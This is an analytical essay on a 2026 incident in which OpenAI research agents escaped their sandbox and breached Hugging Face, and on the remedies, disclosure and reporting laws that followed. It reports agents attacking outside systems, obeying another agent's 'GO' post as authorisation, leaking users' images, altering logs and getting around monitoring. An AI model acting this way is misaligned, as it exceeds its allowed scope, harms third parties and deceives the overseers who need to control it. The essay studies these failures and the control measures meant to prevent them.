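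The agents' written reasoning also shows that they behaved differently. One read the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another recognised that its task didn't cover harm to outside systems and paused, but continued when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An alignment researcher might see good values that gave way under pressure, while a security specialist would notice that the agent accepted an order from another agent with no authority to give it, which is also how prompt injection works.

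Some specialists used both explanations. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Bruce Schneier calls the incident "a major security failure" but also compares the models to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. He argues that people can never specify a goal completely, so forbidding this shortcut would leave others open.

### How OpenAI classified its own failure

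OpenAI's announced remedies draw on most of the traditions in the earlier sections:

| Type of remedy | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Access limits | Tighter control over access to model weights, and restrictions on the research model mainly responsible |
| Confinement | More isolated sandboxes, and networks arranged so that one compromised system doesn't open a way to the internet |
| Monitoring | Compulsory monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as able as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, with automatic alerts |
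| Changes to training | Rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions |

The company also paused some training and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue after an alarm they knew was real. For the most severe alerts, they should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

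None of these measures labels data and restricts where it may go, although some of the harm came from data going where it shouldn't have. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found 53 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI responded by strengthening its defences against data leaks and increasing monitoring.

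OpenAI's description of the incident changed over the summer. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", though it already mentioned a need for better alignment. By September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said OpenAI had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The paper described security incidents as one result of misalignment and said "we need to address both".

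So OpenAI accepted the alignment community's explanation of the cause but followed the security community's view of what to do first. Three of the four measures in the table would restrict or monitor a model whatever its aims. That order is reasonable, because a company can isolate a machine within a week, while new training has to wait for the next model and nobody can prove that it worked. The two approaches can also interfere with each other. OpenAI wants graders to judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. If those graders penalise the model's written reasoning, that reasoning could become less useful to the monitors, as in the Google training run described earlier.

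Neither community was fully satisfied with OpenAI's account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company still considers the problem "mostly prosaic". SecurityWeek, by contrast, suspected that such events are called misalignment to shift the blame away from OpenAI. But OpenAI trained the models, built the sandbox and decided to continue after the alarm, so it is responsible under either reading.

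How OpenAI categorized each incident affected what the public learned. In a separate incident that began in May, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German coding forum, and the company didn't disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face breach with an ordinary security playbook, which led it to disclose the breach the day after it made the connection. But it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications.

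### What one breach can settle

OpenAI's containment failed in the incident. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, but only after the agents had obtained credentials and some internal data. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. OpenAI didn't use the physical separation that Khlaaf and Saxe recommend, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have held. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that companies should improve containment but prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough". This breach doesn't test his forecast, which is about stronger models.

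OpenAI estimates that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run.

In another test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. This is encouraging, but the test measured the effect of those additions and provides little evidence on whether better training would have made containment unnecessary. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. It would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and one agent's discovery had spread to hundreds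 of others within hours.

Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded, and that their access covered 18 days. Outsiders have therefore checked a good deal about how the models behaved, which is what alignment researchers most want to know, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decision on 27 June and the design of the sandbox.

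### Would the law have required a report?

Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Jonathan Snow of California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services agreed about his state's law, telling a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Illinois and New York laws could not have applied in July because both take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

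Whether their wording would cover a similar breach is "far from clear", as Arnold and Llerena (2026) put it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. All three laws define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The altered logs, which became public only after Snow spoke, make this more plausible.
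- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the California law excludes evaluations like this one. But ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.
- The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On the other side, Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading a developer's control, among the kinds of conduct the law is concerned with.

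Bailey was therefore right about the outcome but more certain than the text of the laws justified. Under the deception condition, a company's duty to report also depends on a question about the model's behaviour that may take months to answer. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, and METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs on 26 August, about three weeks after that deadline would have passed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.
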